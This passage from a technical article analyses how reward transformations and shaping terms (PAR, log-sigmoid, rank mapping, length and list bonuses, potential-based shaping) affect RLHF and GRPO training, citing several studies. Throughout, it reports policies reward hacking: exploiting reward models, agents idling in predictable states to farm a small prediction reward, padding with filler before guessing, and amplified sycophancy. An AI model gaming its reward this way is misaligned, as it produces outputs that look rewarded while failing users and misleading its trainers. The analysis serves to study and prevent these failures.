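| Base reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevents the collapse, but it doesn't produce a better policy than the best one from the base reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and present PAR as a way to make it less critical when training stops. They claim in the abstract that PAR leads competing methods by at least 5 percentage points, but its lead over min-max here is 3.8 points.

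The table also complicates the argument for limits. Clipping keeps the reward within a fixed distance of the running mean, yet the clipped run collapsed completely, probably because the mean rises with the policy's scores and raises the limits. Min-max did well for one pass even though it is linear and doesn't shrink high scores more than others. It may have helped by dividing the scores by their full range, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. PAR has a similar effect, because the sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter. This change in scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because a run with the base reward and a larger β reached scores similar to PAR's but had a lower win rate, and min-max failed when training continued for a second pass.

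With GRPO, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking even with the base reward, and PAR was only slightly better late in training. They attribute this to GRPO having no critic. The evidence so far therefore supports PAR mainly for use with PPO.

Their runs also combine the transformation with a length penalty. The pseudocode subtracts 0.01 points for every token beyond 300 before it applies the sigmoid, so a 400-token response loses one point. If the response would otherwise have tied with the reference, its reward falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If it would have been 4 points ahead, its reward falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. Because of the sigmoid, the penalty is severe for average responses and almost irrelevant for those with the highest reward model scores.

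### Good enough on every count

PAR has a forerunner in the log-sigmoid reward, log σ(r − r_ref). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive it from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to

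π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty takes this form if the reward is log P(good), which is log σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley-Terry model.

They illustrate the effect with two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With the base reward and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the slightly better one relative to the other by 10. With the log-sigmoid, it multiplies them by 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably, so the smaller factor is more sensible.

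The log-sigmoid and PAR treat high scores alike but low scores very differently. The table shows what remains of a one-point gap at three positions relative to the reference:

| Scores relative to the reference | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| −5 and −4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The log-sigmoid therefore mostly rewards improving poor responses, while PAR gives almost no reward for making a very poor response slightly better.

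Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model and separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the scores for each prompt, which they estimated by assuming the scores are Gaussian. This estimate can still be close when the scores have two peaks. For two equal clusters at 0 and 3 with standard deviations of 1, it gives 3.37, and the true value is 3.52.

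The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance from the reference policy, according to two separate judge models. At equal distance, the base scores of the trained policy's responses were also more concentrated, with fewer very low or very high scores. In this case the scores narrowed because training changed the responses themselves.

Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount. The log-sigmoid alone made results worse. Without a reference for each prompt, the curve flattens at an arbitrary score, which may be far too low for one prompt and too high for any response to reach on another.

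The benefit is less clear in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, where the log-sigmoid had the best peak result but ended below the starting model. They compared policies after equal amounts of training, whereas Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared them at equal distances from the reference policy. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because a policy that moves further with the same amount of training has more opportunity to exploit the reward model.

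The same derivation gives a rule for combining several rewards. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the chance that it is good on both counts is the product of the two chances, so the log of that chance is the sum of the two log-sigmoid rewards. For example, if one response has a 90% chance on each count and another has 45% on one and 99% on the other, their base scores add up to the same total, because the second response's strength offsets its weakness. The sum of the log-sigmoid rewards is higher for the first response, which is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both counts. Developers usually add shaping terms directly to the base score, so a large format bonus can offset poor content in the same way.

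### Replacing scores with ranks

Rank mapping keeps only the order of the scores. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward for a response is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that outscores 80% of them gets 0.8. If scores never tie, the reference policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because 30% of its responses fall in the lowest 30%, and likewise for every other share. The mapping therefore removes double peaks, long tails and differences between prompts in how scores are distributed. *InfAlign* (2024) uses the same mapping and points out that any two reward models that rank the responses alike give identical results, whatever their scales.

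The rewards are evenly spread only under the reference policy. As training succeeds, they move towards 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy's average reward is 0.90 on every prompt, regardless of the original distribution.

Replacing scores with ranks can also remove useful information. Suppose half the responses are right, half are wrong, and the reward model gives each half a tight cluster of scores. After rank mapping, a quarter of the variance lies within the two halves, however tight the clusters were. Training then strongly pushes the policy to favor some right answers over others because of differences that may be pure noise.

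Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, apply the idea to GRPO. They rank the N responses in a group and replace the usual advantage with

Φ⁻¹((rank − ½) / N)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Tied responses share the average of their values. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 1.53 in size, compared with 2.65 under ordinary GRPO.

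For continuous scores, the advantages approximate a bell curve. But the experiments use automatic checks of the final answer, which often give only 1 or 0. Averaging the ties then changes the size of the advantages but still leaves only two values. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.53. If four are correct, the advantage of each falls from 1.00 to 0.77. The method therefore reduces the influence of rare successes more than that of common ones.

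Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about images, using the ranks and a second technique that redistributes credit among a response's tokens. Training with the ranks alone beat GRPO by 0.2, 1.4 and 3.9 points on the three benchmarks where they report both, although the GRPO figures come from an earlier paper. The full method did better still on those three, but fell below the untrained model on two others, by 0.9 and 8.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that these drops may be due to sparse successes and weak information about individual tokens. They did not test the ranks with a reward model trained on preferences.

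### What happens to the order

The table compares these methods on the bread answers. It shows the advantages that GRPO would compute from each reward, with 1.0 as the reference score for PAR and the log-sigmoid. The rank column uses Chen and colleagues' formula, and the length penalty is half a point per 100 words.

| Answer | Base reward | PAR | Log-sigmoid | Ranks | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
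| Full | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Short | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.32 | 0.85 |
| Wrong | −1.65 | −1.64 | −1.70 | −1.15 | −1.70 |

PAR barely changes anything here, because the sigmoid is almost straight near the reference and GRPO removes the difference in scale. The other two transformations keep the answers in the same order but change the gaps between them. The log-sigmoid brings the three correct answers closer together. Ranking pushes them apart and gives the short answer a negative advantage, even though it is correct, because it comes third out of four.

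A monotone transformation of one prompt's scores uses only the scores, so two responses with equal scores get equal rewards whatever their style. The transformation therefore can't introduce a preference that the reward model lacked, but it can strengthen or weaken an existing one. If the full answer outscored the short one because of its length, the gap in advantage due to length grows from 0.82 to 1.47 with ranks, or shrinks to 0.50 with the log-sigmoid.

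Wang, Nagpal and colleagues observed this weakening in practice. Policies trained on the base rewards increasingly formatted helpful answers as lists and told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both were much rarer with the log-sigmoid, although the reward contained no term for either. This is probably because a list adds little to the log-sigmoid reward when a response already scores well above the reference.

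None of these transformations can rank the short answer above the full one, but the length penalty can, because it depends on length as well as the score. It can therefore correct a reward model that overvalues length, but it can also penalise an answer that needed its 300 words.

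## Why does a shaping term become a preference for a style?

A bonus for lists makes the trained policy use lists more often, and a penalty for length makes it write fewer long answers. Even a very small term can do this, because its effect depends on its size relative to the KL penalty's β, which is often far smaller than the spread of the base rewards.

### From a bonus to a habit

As before, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by treating the probability of each response as a separate variable. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so the quantity

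R(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives the formula.

Suppose a developer adds δ points to every response that contains a list. At equal base reward, this bonus **multiplies the odds that a response contains a list by exp(δ/β)**. If 20% of the reference policy's answers contain lists, the odds are 1 to 4. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds become 1.85 to 1, so 65% of answers contain lists.

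| β | Factor on the odds | Share of answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.98% |

These values of β are not extreme, since Chu used 0.004 with GRPO. At that weight, ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a bonus of 0.01 would raise the share of lists from 20% to 75%.

The calculation works if answers with and without lists have the same distribution of base rewards, even if individual rewards differ, because the base reward then has the same effect on both groups and cancels from the odds. A bonus of 0.1 would be hard to see in a histogram of scores with a standard deviation of 0.80, yet the formula still gives 65%. The calculation becomes less reliable when β is much smaller than the spread, because the best policy then puts nearly all its weight on a few top-scoring answers, and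 the share of lists depends on whether those answers contain them.

The bonus can also outweigh a loss of quality. If turning an explanation into a list lowers its base reward by 0.05, the list version still scores 0.05 higher, and its odds rise by a factor of 2.7. The two versions score the same only when the list lowers the base reward by 0.1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for any trait that a response either has or lacks. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies equally to lists. With p the trait's share under the reference policy, the share changes by

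p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(R/β) among responses with the trait, m₀ the average among those without it, and Z the average over all responses. The factor p(1 − p) is small when a trait is very rare or nearly universal. With δ/β = 2, a style in 1% of answers rises only to 7%, and one in 99% of them has almost no room left to grow.

The averages m₁ and m₀ give great weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very high-scoring responses with a trait can make it more common, even if responses with the trait score worse on average. A hand-written bonus therefore adds to whatever tendency the base reward already has, which may run in the opposite direction.

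A different KL penalty changes the result less than one might expect. The usual penalty averages the log-ratio of the two policies over the trained policy's responses. The forward KL divergence averages it over the reference policy's responses instead, which makes it costly to abandon anything the reference policy does. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), the best policy then gives each option a probability of

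β · π_ref / (c − R)

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the list example at β = 0.05, this again gives 65%. At β = 0.01 it gives 92% instead of 99.98%. Lists still dominate once the bonus is large compared with β, but more answers without lists survive.

### What limits the effect in a finite run

The formulas describe where training would end, and a real run may stop long before. Take a simplified policy with a single adjustable number, the log-odds of using a list, and let u be how far training has raised it. The gradient of the objective is

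p · (1 − p) · (δ − β · u)

It reaches zero at u = δ/β, matching the earlier formula. But u is close to zero at the start, so β has almost no influence then. Starting from 20%, runs with β = 0.05 and β = 0.004 both reach about 26% after the same number of equal-sized updates. The first would eventually settle at 65% and the second at nearly 100%, so a short pilot run with a small β can look harmless.

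Rare styles also spread slowly, because the factor p(1 − p) is about 16 times smaller for a style in 1% of answers than for one in 20%. If the policy never samples a style, that style never receives the bonus.

Clipping in PPO and GRPO can stop a sudden jump in style, but it offers little protection against a steady drift over thousands of small updates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, for small enough update steps, the probability ratios stay so close to 1 that clipping never applies.

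A network can also use a style more often than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a language model may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly, and that training at small β then tends towards the high-reward policies the model can represent most easily. Those include policies that give nearly the same response every time. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction, so it doesn't give the size of the excess.

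### When the base rewards tie

When base rewards are equal, even a tiny bonus determines which response scores highest. Best-of-N selection, which Shapira and colleagues also analyse, samples N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If 20% of samples contain lists, at least one of eight samples will contain a list 83% of the time. When the base rewards tie, a bonus of either 0.001 or 10 for lists therefore raises the share of returned responses with lists from 20% to 83%.

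GRPO has a similar sensitivity because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight responses have the same base reward, and a length bonus rises evenly from 0 for the shortest to 0.05 for the longest. The standard deviation is only 0.016, so the division makes the differences 61 times larger:

| Response, from shortest to longest | Length bonus | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
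|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | −0.025 | −1.53 |
| 2 | 0.007 | −0.018 | −1.09 |
| 3 | 0.014 | −0.011 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.021 | −0.004 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.029 | +0.004 | +0.22 |
| 6 | 0.036 | +0.011 | +0.65 |
| 7 | 0.043 | +0.018 | +1.09 |
| 8 | 0.050 | +0.025 | +1.53 |

The last column would be the same for any bonus between 0 and 5. Reducing the weight of the bonus doesn't help unless the standard deviation becomes as small as the tiny constant that many implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

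Exact ties are common when the base reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For groups of eight answers, 43% are entirely wrong if the policy solves the problem 10% of the time, and 43% are entirely right if it solves the problem 90% of the time. In these groups, the update rewards only the length bonus.

A reward model with continuous scores rarely produces exact ties, but near-ties have much the same effect. If the base rewards in a group are unrelated to length and have a standard deviation of 0.02, the bonus in the table accounts for 40% of the variance in the shaped rewards, compared with 0.04% if the standard deviation is 0.80. Clipping and reward clustering create ties by design, so a style bonus has more influence when added after either of them than when added to the original scores.

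The division also changes how far a style can spread. Return to the simplified policy, with a bonus δ for lists and no other difference in reward. In a group of eight with k lists, the reward part of the GRPO update raises the log-odds of lists in proportion to

√(k · (8 − k)) / 8

which doesn't contain δ. When 20% of answers contain lists, this averages 0.34, compared with 0.014 for a bonus of 0.1 without division. The push is 24 times as strong. If the base rewards tied on every prompt throughout training, the KL penalty at β = 0.05 would not balance the push until practically every answer contained a list.

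### A small reward that took over training

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this kind of amplification in agents, language models that act in an environment over many steps, trained with GRPO. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based tasks, an agent had up to 50 steps and received 10 points for success and none for failure. Success is rare early in training, so Wang tried the common remedy of adding a reward at every step.

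At each step the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The extra reward was

λ · (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

where Φ_t is the score at step t and λ was normally 0.1. When we add up these rewards over an attempt, the intermediate scores cancel and leave λ · (Φ_T − Φ_0), with T the last step. The total can't exceed 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

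Wang's first proposition explains why this limit gives little protection. In a group where every attempt fails, the task rewards tie. The rewards then differ only by λ times the accumulated prediction score s_i and by a small penalty for invalid actions. If the prediction term accounts for most of the spread, the advantage becomes approximately

(s_i − s̄) / σ_s

where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the s_i. The weight λ cancels, as any common factor does under GRPO's division.

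In all-fail groups, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in size with the division and about 0.1 without it. They could be so large because the software normalised individual steps instead of whole attempts. An advantage can reach about 14 in a pool of 200 steps, from four attempts of 50 steps each, but only 1.5 in a pool of four whole attempts. With λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages were between 7.2 and 9.1 in size, with no trend, and success fell to 1% or less in every case.

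The table shows success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters, evaluated on 140 games after training:

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Divide by standard deviation | 42.9% |
| Yes | Divide by standard deviation | 0.7% |
| Yes | Divide, but drop groups where every attempt fails | 40.7% |
| Yes | Subtract the mean only | 52.9% |
| No | Subtract the mean only | 57.9% |

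The collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed almost nothing. They had found predictable situations and stayed in them. Gradually reducing λ to zero did not reverse a decline that had already begun, although an agent avoided collapse when the reduction finished early enough.

The penalty for invalid actions may confound the test of different weights. It was 0.1, ten times the smallest λ. If it dominated the spread in the run with that λ, the advantages would also be independent of λ, but for a different reason. Wang acknowledges that the test can't separate the two explanations and relies instead on runs with the same penalty but no prediction reward, which did not collapse.

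One control used random rewards that varied as much from step to step as the prediction reward did, but that the agent couldn't influence. Success during training fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO, but the agent never collapsed completely. The random rewards added noise, whereas a reward that the policy can influence also pushes training in a consistent direction. A bonus for length, lists or tone is a reward of this kind, because a language model can easily change all three.

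The damage also depended on the algorithm. Agents trained with PPO, or with two other methods that don't divide by a group's standard deviation, did not collapse under the same reward. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each, and all the main experiments use one family of models and one kind of prediction reward. The experiments show that a small added reward can dominate GRPO training when task rewards tie. The claim that a style bonus would do the same is an inference from the shared algebra, and a single response is a much simpler setting than a 50-step task.

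### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Wang's reward resembles potential-based shaping, which can leave the best policy unchanged. An early experiment with a simulated bicycle showed the need for such a method. The researchers, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

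Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and reward each move from s to s′ with

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. An agent that gains potential by approaching the goal loses it again by moving away. With no discount (γ = 1), a full circle earns exactly zero.

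Their theorem says that any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The proof uses Q(s, a), the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Adding F changes it to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the actions keep their order. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that an added reward without this form isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless we know more about the task.

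Tasks that end need an extra condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps and found that the total return changes from U to

U + γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting potential Φ(s_0) is harmless because the agent's actions can't affect it, but the final potential Φ(s_N) can do harm because those actions determine the state in which the episode ends.

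Grześ gives an example with two possible final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Starting from a state with zero potential, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. For any γ above 10/99, the agent now prefers the state with no reward.

The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Setting the final shaping reward to zero instead doesn't work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the total. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that each move subtracts the potential the previous move added, so the last move must subtract the rest. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) still gives this as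 the only requirement on the potential in finite episodes.

The prediction reward doesn't meet these conditions. Wang notes that Φ depends on the policy's own predictions, whereas the original theorem assumes a potential independent of the policy. Counting the latest prediction as part of the state might avoid this, but the final potential would still not be zero. The theorem also concerns total returns and doesn't cover dividing the rewards for individual steps by their spread.

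### A whole response as one episode

To apply the theorem to a language model, we treat the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The episode ends with the response. Without discounting, the shaping rewards for all the tokens add up to

Φ(x, y) − Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the potential of the prompt alone and Φ(x, y) that of the finished response.

The length penalty on the bread answers shows the two possibilities. Let the potential fall by half a point for every 100 words written, so that each word costs 0.005 points. If the final potential must be zero, the last move refunds everything charged so far:

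| Answer | Base score | Charged while writing | Reward with refund | Reward without refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.0 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 1.4 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| Short | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.90 |

The refund keeps the penalty from changing which answer is best, whereas the ordinary length penalty, which has no refund, reverses the order of the answers.

If the final potential is zero, potential-based shaping changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, −Φ(x). As with centring, this changes neither the best policy under a KL penalty nor GRPO's advantages, provided each response gets one total score. Potential-based shaping can therefore remove peaks caused by differences between prompts, but it can't narrow the spread of total rewards for one prompt.

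If the final potential depends on the response, it can represent any style bonus at all. Set the potential to zero until the response ends and then to the value of the bonus, and the shaping rewards add up to exactly that bonus. Writing a term as a sum of potential differences, as Chu does in claiming policy invariance for learned shaping, therefore guarantees nothing without the condition on the final potential. **The theorem does not protect a bonus or penalty that changes the relative total rewards of finished responses.**

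A bonus may leave the highest-scoring response unchanged. If the top response leads by 0.6 points, a 0.1 bonus for another response won't close the gap. But under a KL penalty, the best policy is a distribution over many responses, and any bonus that only some of them get changes that distribution.

The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Shaping with a final potential of zero can help PPO's critic learn by giving it information before the response ends, but it can't keep pushing the policy towards a particular kind of response. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the same limitation for an agent whose only reward is for reaching a goal. With a final potential of zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper's method allows the best policy to change so that the agent can learn faster.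 A developer who adds a length penalty to get shorter answers wants a lasting change in behaviour, so the guarantee would defeat the purpose.

### Intended preferences and biases

A useful style term must change what the policy prefers, so the developer has to decide how large the change should be. Users may want shorter answers, and a length penalty that reflects this is appropriate. The penalty becomes a bias when it favours the shorter of two answers with equal content more strongly than the intended raters would.

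The Bradley-Terry model lets us put this on the same scale as the rewards. Suppose raters compare two versions of an answer with the same content, one 100 words shorter than the other, and 60% prefer the shorter one. The reward difference that matches their preference is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. If the base reward already favours the shorter version by b points and the penalty adds δ, the bias is

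b + δ − 0.41

The same penalty of half a point can therefore be too weak, about right or too strong:

| Base reward's preference for the shorter version | After the penalty | Bias towards brevity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| −0.09 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the reward model favours long answers so strongly that the penalty only partly corrects it. In the last row, the reward model already matches the raters, so the whole penalty is bias. Shapira and colleagues attribute a systematic tilt in a learned reward to the raters' preferences. A hand-written term instead reflects the developer's estimate of what raters want, or of what the reward model gets wrong.

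Even an unbiased reward can produce a policy that strongly favours one style. With a reward difference of 0.41 and β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the shorter version by about 3,300, so the policy would almost always choose it, although 40% of raters prefer the longer one. Only at β = 1 would the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, matching the raters' 60–40 split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this concentration to the aim of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove.

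Shortening an answer can also remove content. Cutting the full answer about bread from 300 words to 200 without losing any information would clearly improve it. Replacing it with the 60-word answer loses the advice on kneading, temperature and timing, and lowers the base score by 0.8. With a penalty of half a point per 100 words, the 200-word answer has a reward of 1.00 and the 60-word answer 0.90, so the better answer still ranks first.

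The final policy also depends on how often the reference policy writes each kind of answer. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy writes the short answer 20 times as often as the tightened one, because leaving things out is easier than writing concisely. Without the penalty, the tightened answer's lead of 0.8 points would make it about 150 times as common as the short one after training. The penalty cuts that lead to 0.1, which leaves the short answer about seven times as common as the tightened one. The policy mostly saves words by leaving information out, although the developer wanted the same information in fewer words.

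## What happened when shaping terms were used?

In published training runs, shaping terms have ruined some policies and improved others. Isolating a term's effect requires a control run that differs only in that term, because a comparison with the untrained model also includes everything else that training changed.

### Paying for longer reasoning

In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wanted their model to write more. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to make yes-or-no judgements for Netflix, such as whether a user's query breaks the guidelines on sensitive content. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and earns 1 point if its answer matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't.

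With this reward alone, GRPO lowered the model's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the two labels equal weight, from 0.805 to 0.749 on the query task. The average response shrank from about 300 tokens to 170. Dong and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to guess because guessing earned at least as much reward as reasoning.

They tried three length terms to prevent this. Below, r is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't, and L is the response length in tokens. The target length was 1,000 tokens and λ was 0.0002.

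| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unlimited bonus | r plus an amount that keeps growing with L |
| Penalty below the target | r + λ · min(0, L − 1,000) |
| Bonus for correct answers | r + λ · L if the answer is correct and L is below 1,000, otherwise r |

They tested the terms on the query task and on a harder one, judging whether a recommended title suits the user's request:

| Reward | F1, queries | Tokens | F1, titles | Tokens |
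|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| Correctness only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Unlimited bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Penalty below the target | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Bonus for correct answers | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

With the unlimited bonus, the policy wrote repetitive nonsense up to the 8,192-token limit. Dong and colleagues describe this bonus only in words, but if it were 0.0002 points per token, a response of the maximum length would earn 1.64 points, more than a correct answer earns. The policy's F1 score was 0.21, while random guessing would give about 0.4 to 0.5 unless one label were very rare. This suggests that many responses reached the limit before they gave an answer.

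The penalty for falling below the target length lowers the reward of a 300-token response by only 0.14 points. But by the earlier formula, that difference changes the odds 33-fold at the paper's β of 0.04. Responses grew almost exactly to the target, but the added text was coherent filler followed by a guess. Compared with training on correctness only, responses were 820 tokens longer, but F1 on the query task was only 0.011 higher.

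The bonus for correct answers did best on both tasks. Its formula gives a correct answer 1.20 points at 999 tokens but only 1.00 at 1,000, and the average response was just under 1,000 tokens long.

Dong and colleagues credit the condition that the answer must be correct. But a response made of filler and a lucky guess also earns this bonus, so the condition doesn't directly reward useful reasoning. It increases the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer of 980 tokens from 1.00 to 1.20. It isn't obvious why a larger difference should turn filler into useful reasoning.

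The runs differ only in the reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of each term. The F1 scores are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation below 0.01. The score of 0.210 for the run with the unlimited bonus is puzzling, because Dong and colleagues say they report the checkpoint with the best validation score. An early checkpoint from that run, saved before the responses grew, should have scored close to 0.805.

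The only reported target length is more than three times the model's original average. A target of 300 tokens would have prevented the shortening without encouraging longer responses, and it might have worked as well.

### Penalising short wrong answers

Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, saw a similar shortening in models that answer questions about images. Their framework, HARMO, includes a penalty that applies only to wrong answers:

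−clip(L_min − L_i, 0, P_max)

Here L_i is the length of the wrong answer, L_min is the length of the shortest correct answer in the same group, and P_max is the largest penalty allowed. The clip keeps the value between 0 and P_max.

Suppose a group contains correct answers of 120 and 300 tokens and wrong answers of 80 and 200 tokens, and P_max is 0.5. If correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0 before the penalty, the rewards are:

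| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, 120 tokens | 1 |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 1 |
| Wrong, 80 tokens | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 0 |

The longer correct answer gets no more reward than the shorter one, so the policy has no direct incentive to pad correct answers. It could still avoid the penalty by padding wrong ones. If the formula measures length in tokens, falling short by a single token triggers the full half-point penalty.

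Gulhane and Indurthi plot response length with and without the length penalty. This comparison isolates the penalty's effect on length, which declined steadily without the penalty and stabilised with it. Their best 3-billion-parameter model improved by 9.5% on average across general and mathematical benchmarks, and by 16% on the mathematical ones alone. These gains are for the whole framework, which also includes automatic answer checks, a reward model for open-ended questions and a reward for correct formatting. They show that hand-written terms can be part of a successful reward, but not how much the length penalty contributed.

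Two other choices affect how strongly HARMO's terms can shape style. HARMO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small penalty stays small when the responses' other rewards are equal. But it replaces the reference policy with the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the KL penalty limits change within an iteration, but changes can build up across iterations. If a term doubled the odds of some style in each of three iterations, the odds would end up eight times as high.

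### Paying for shorter reasoning

Models trained to reason at length often have the opposite problem and spend thousands of tokens on easy questions. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to shorten the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model. They trained it with GRPO on 40,000 maths problems.

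| Method | How length affects the reward |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts off responses at a limit, so unfinished ones count as wrong |
| Group comparison | Subtracts α · σ((L − mean) / standard deviation) from correct answers, using the lengths in the group |
| L1-Max | Gives correct answers between 0 and 1, depending on their length relative to a budget set for the question |
| LASER | Adds 0.5 to correct answers no longer than a target |
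| LASER-D | Works like LASER, but with separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems |

LASER-D updates its target lengths during training. Each target is the shortest length at which at least one correct response per group should fit. With eight responses per problem, the target must cover a sixth of responses to easy problems, a third for medium ones and all of them for hard ones. The term therefore puts strong pressure on length for easy problems and almost none for hard ones.

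The results below are averages over four maths benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.9% | 10,177 |
| Truncation at 8,192 tokens | 55.3% | 2,915 |
| Truncation at 4,096 tokens | 49.4% | 1,646 |
| Group comparison, α = 0.1 | 55.1% | 3,402 |
| L1-Max, 4,096 tokens | 51.4% | 1,245 |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 57.1% | 2,895 |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 60.2% | 4,509 |
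| LASER-D, minimum target 4,096 | 60.3% | 3,520 |

Truncation at 8,192 tokens and LASER with a target of 2,048 can be compared fairly because their responses both average about 2,900 tokens. LASER is 1.8 points more accurate. It only withholds a bonus from a long correct answer, whereas truncation treats the answer as wrong. This difference matters most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, over 75% of responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on the easier MATH500. Truncation at 4,096 tokens lowered accuracy by 9.7 points on AIME and 6.2 on MATH500.

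The group comparison favours the shorter of two correct answers, even when both are already short. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy during training fell at first while the total reward rose, which they describe as reward hacking. On MATH500, accuracy dropped from 83.9% to between 74% and 78%, depending on α.

Changing α had little effect on response length. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.4 reduced the average response on MATH500 only from 1,193 tokens to 1,069. This fits the earlier calculation about ties, which showed that when every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's division cancels the length term's weight. LASER gives equal rewards to all correct answers below the target length, so a group containing only such answers doesn't push the model to write shorter ones.

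The comparisons among these methods show how the form of a length reward matters, but not that shortening raised accuracy above the original model's 56.9%. The original had not been through this reinforcement learning, and the main results include no run that rewarded only correctness at full length, so the gain may come partly or entirely from the extra maths training.

It also shrinks with model size. LASER-DE, a variant that is more lenient towards long wrong answers, gave these results:

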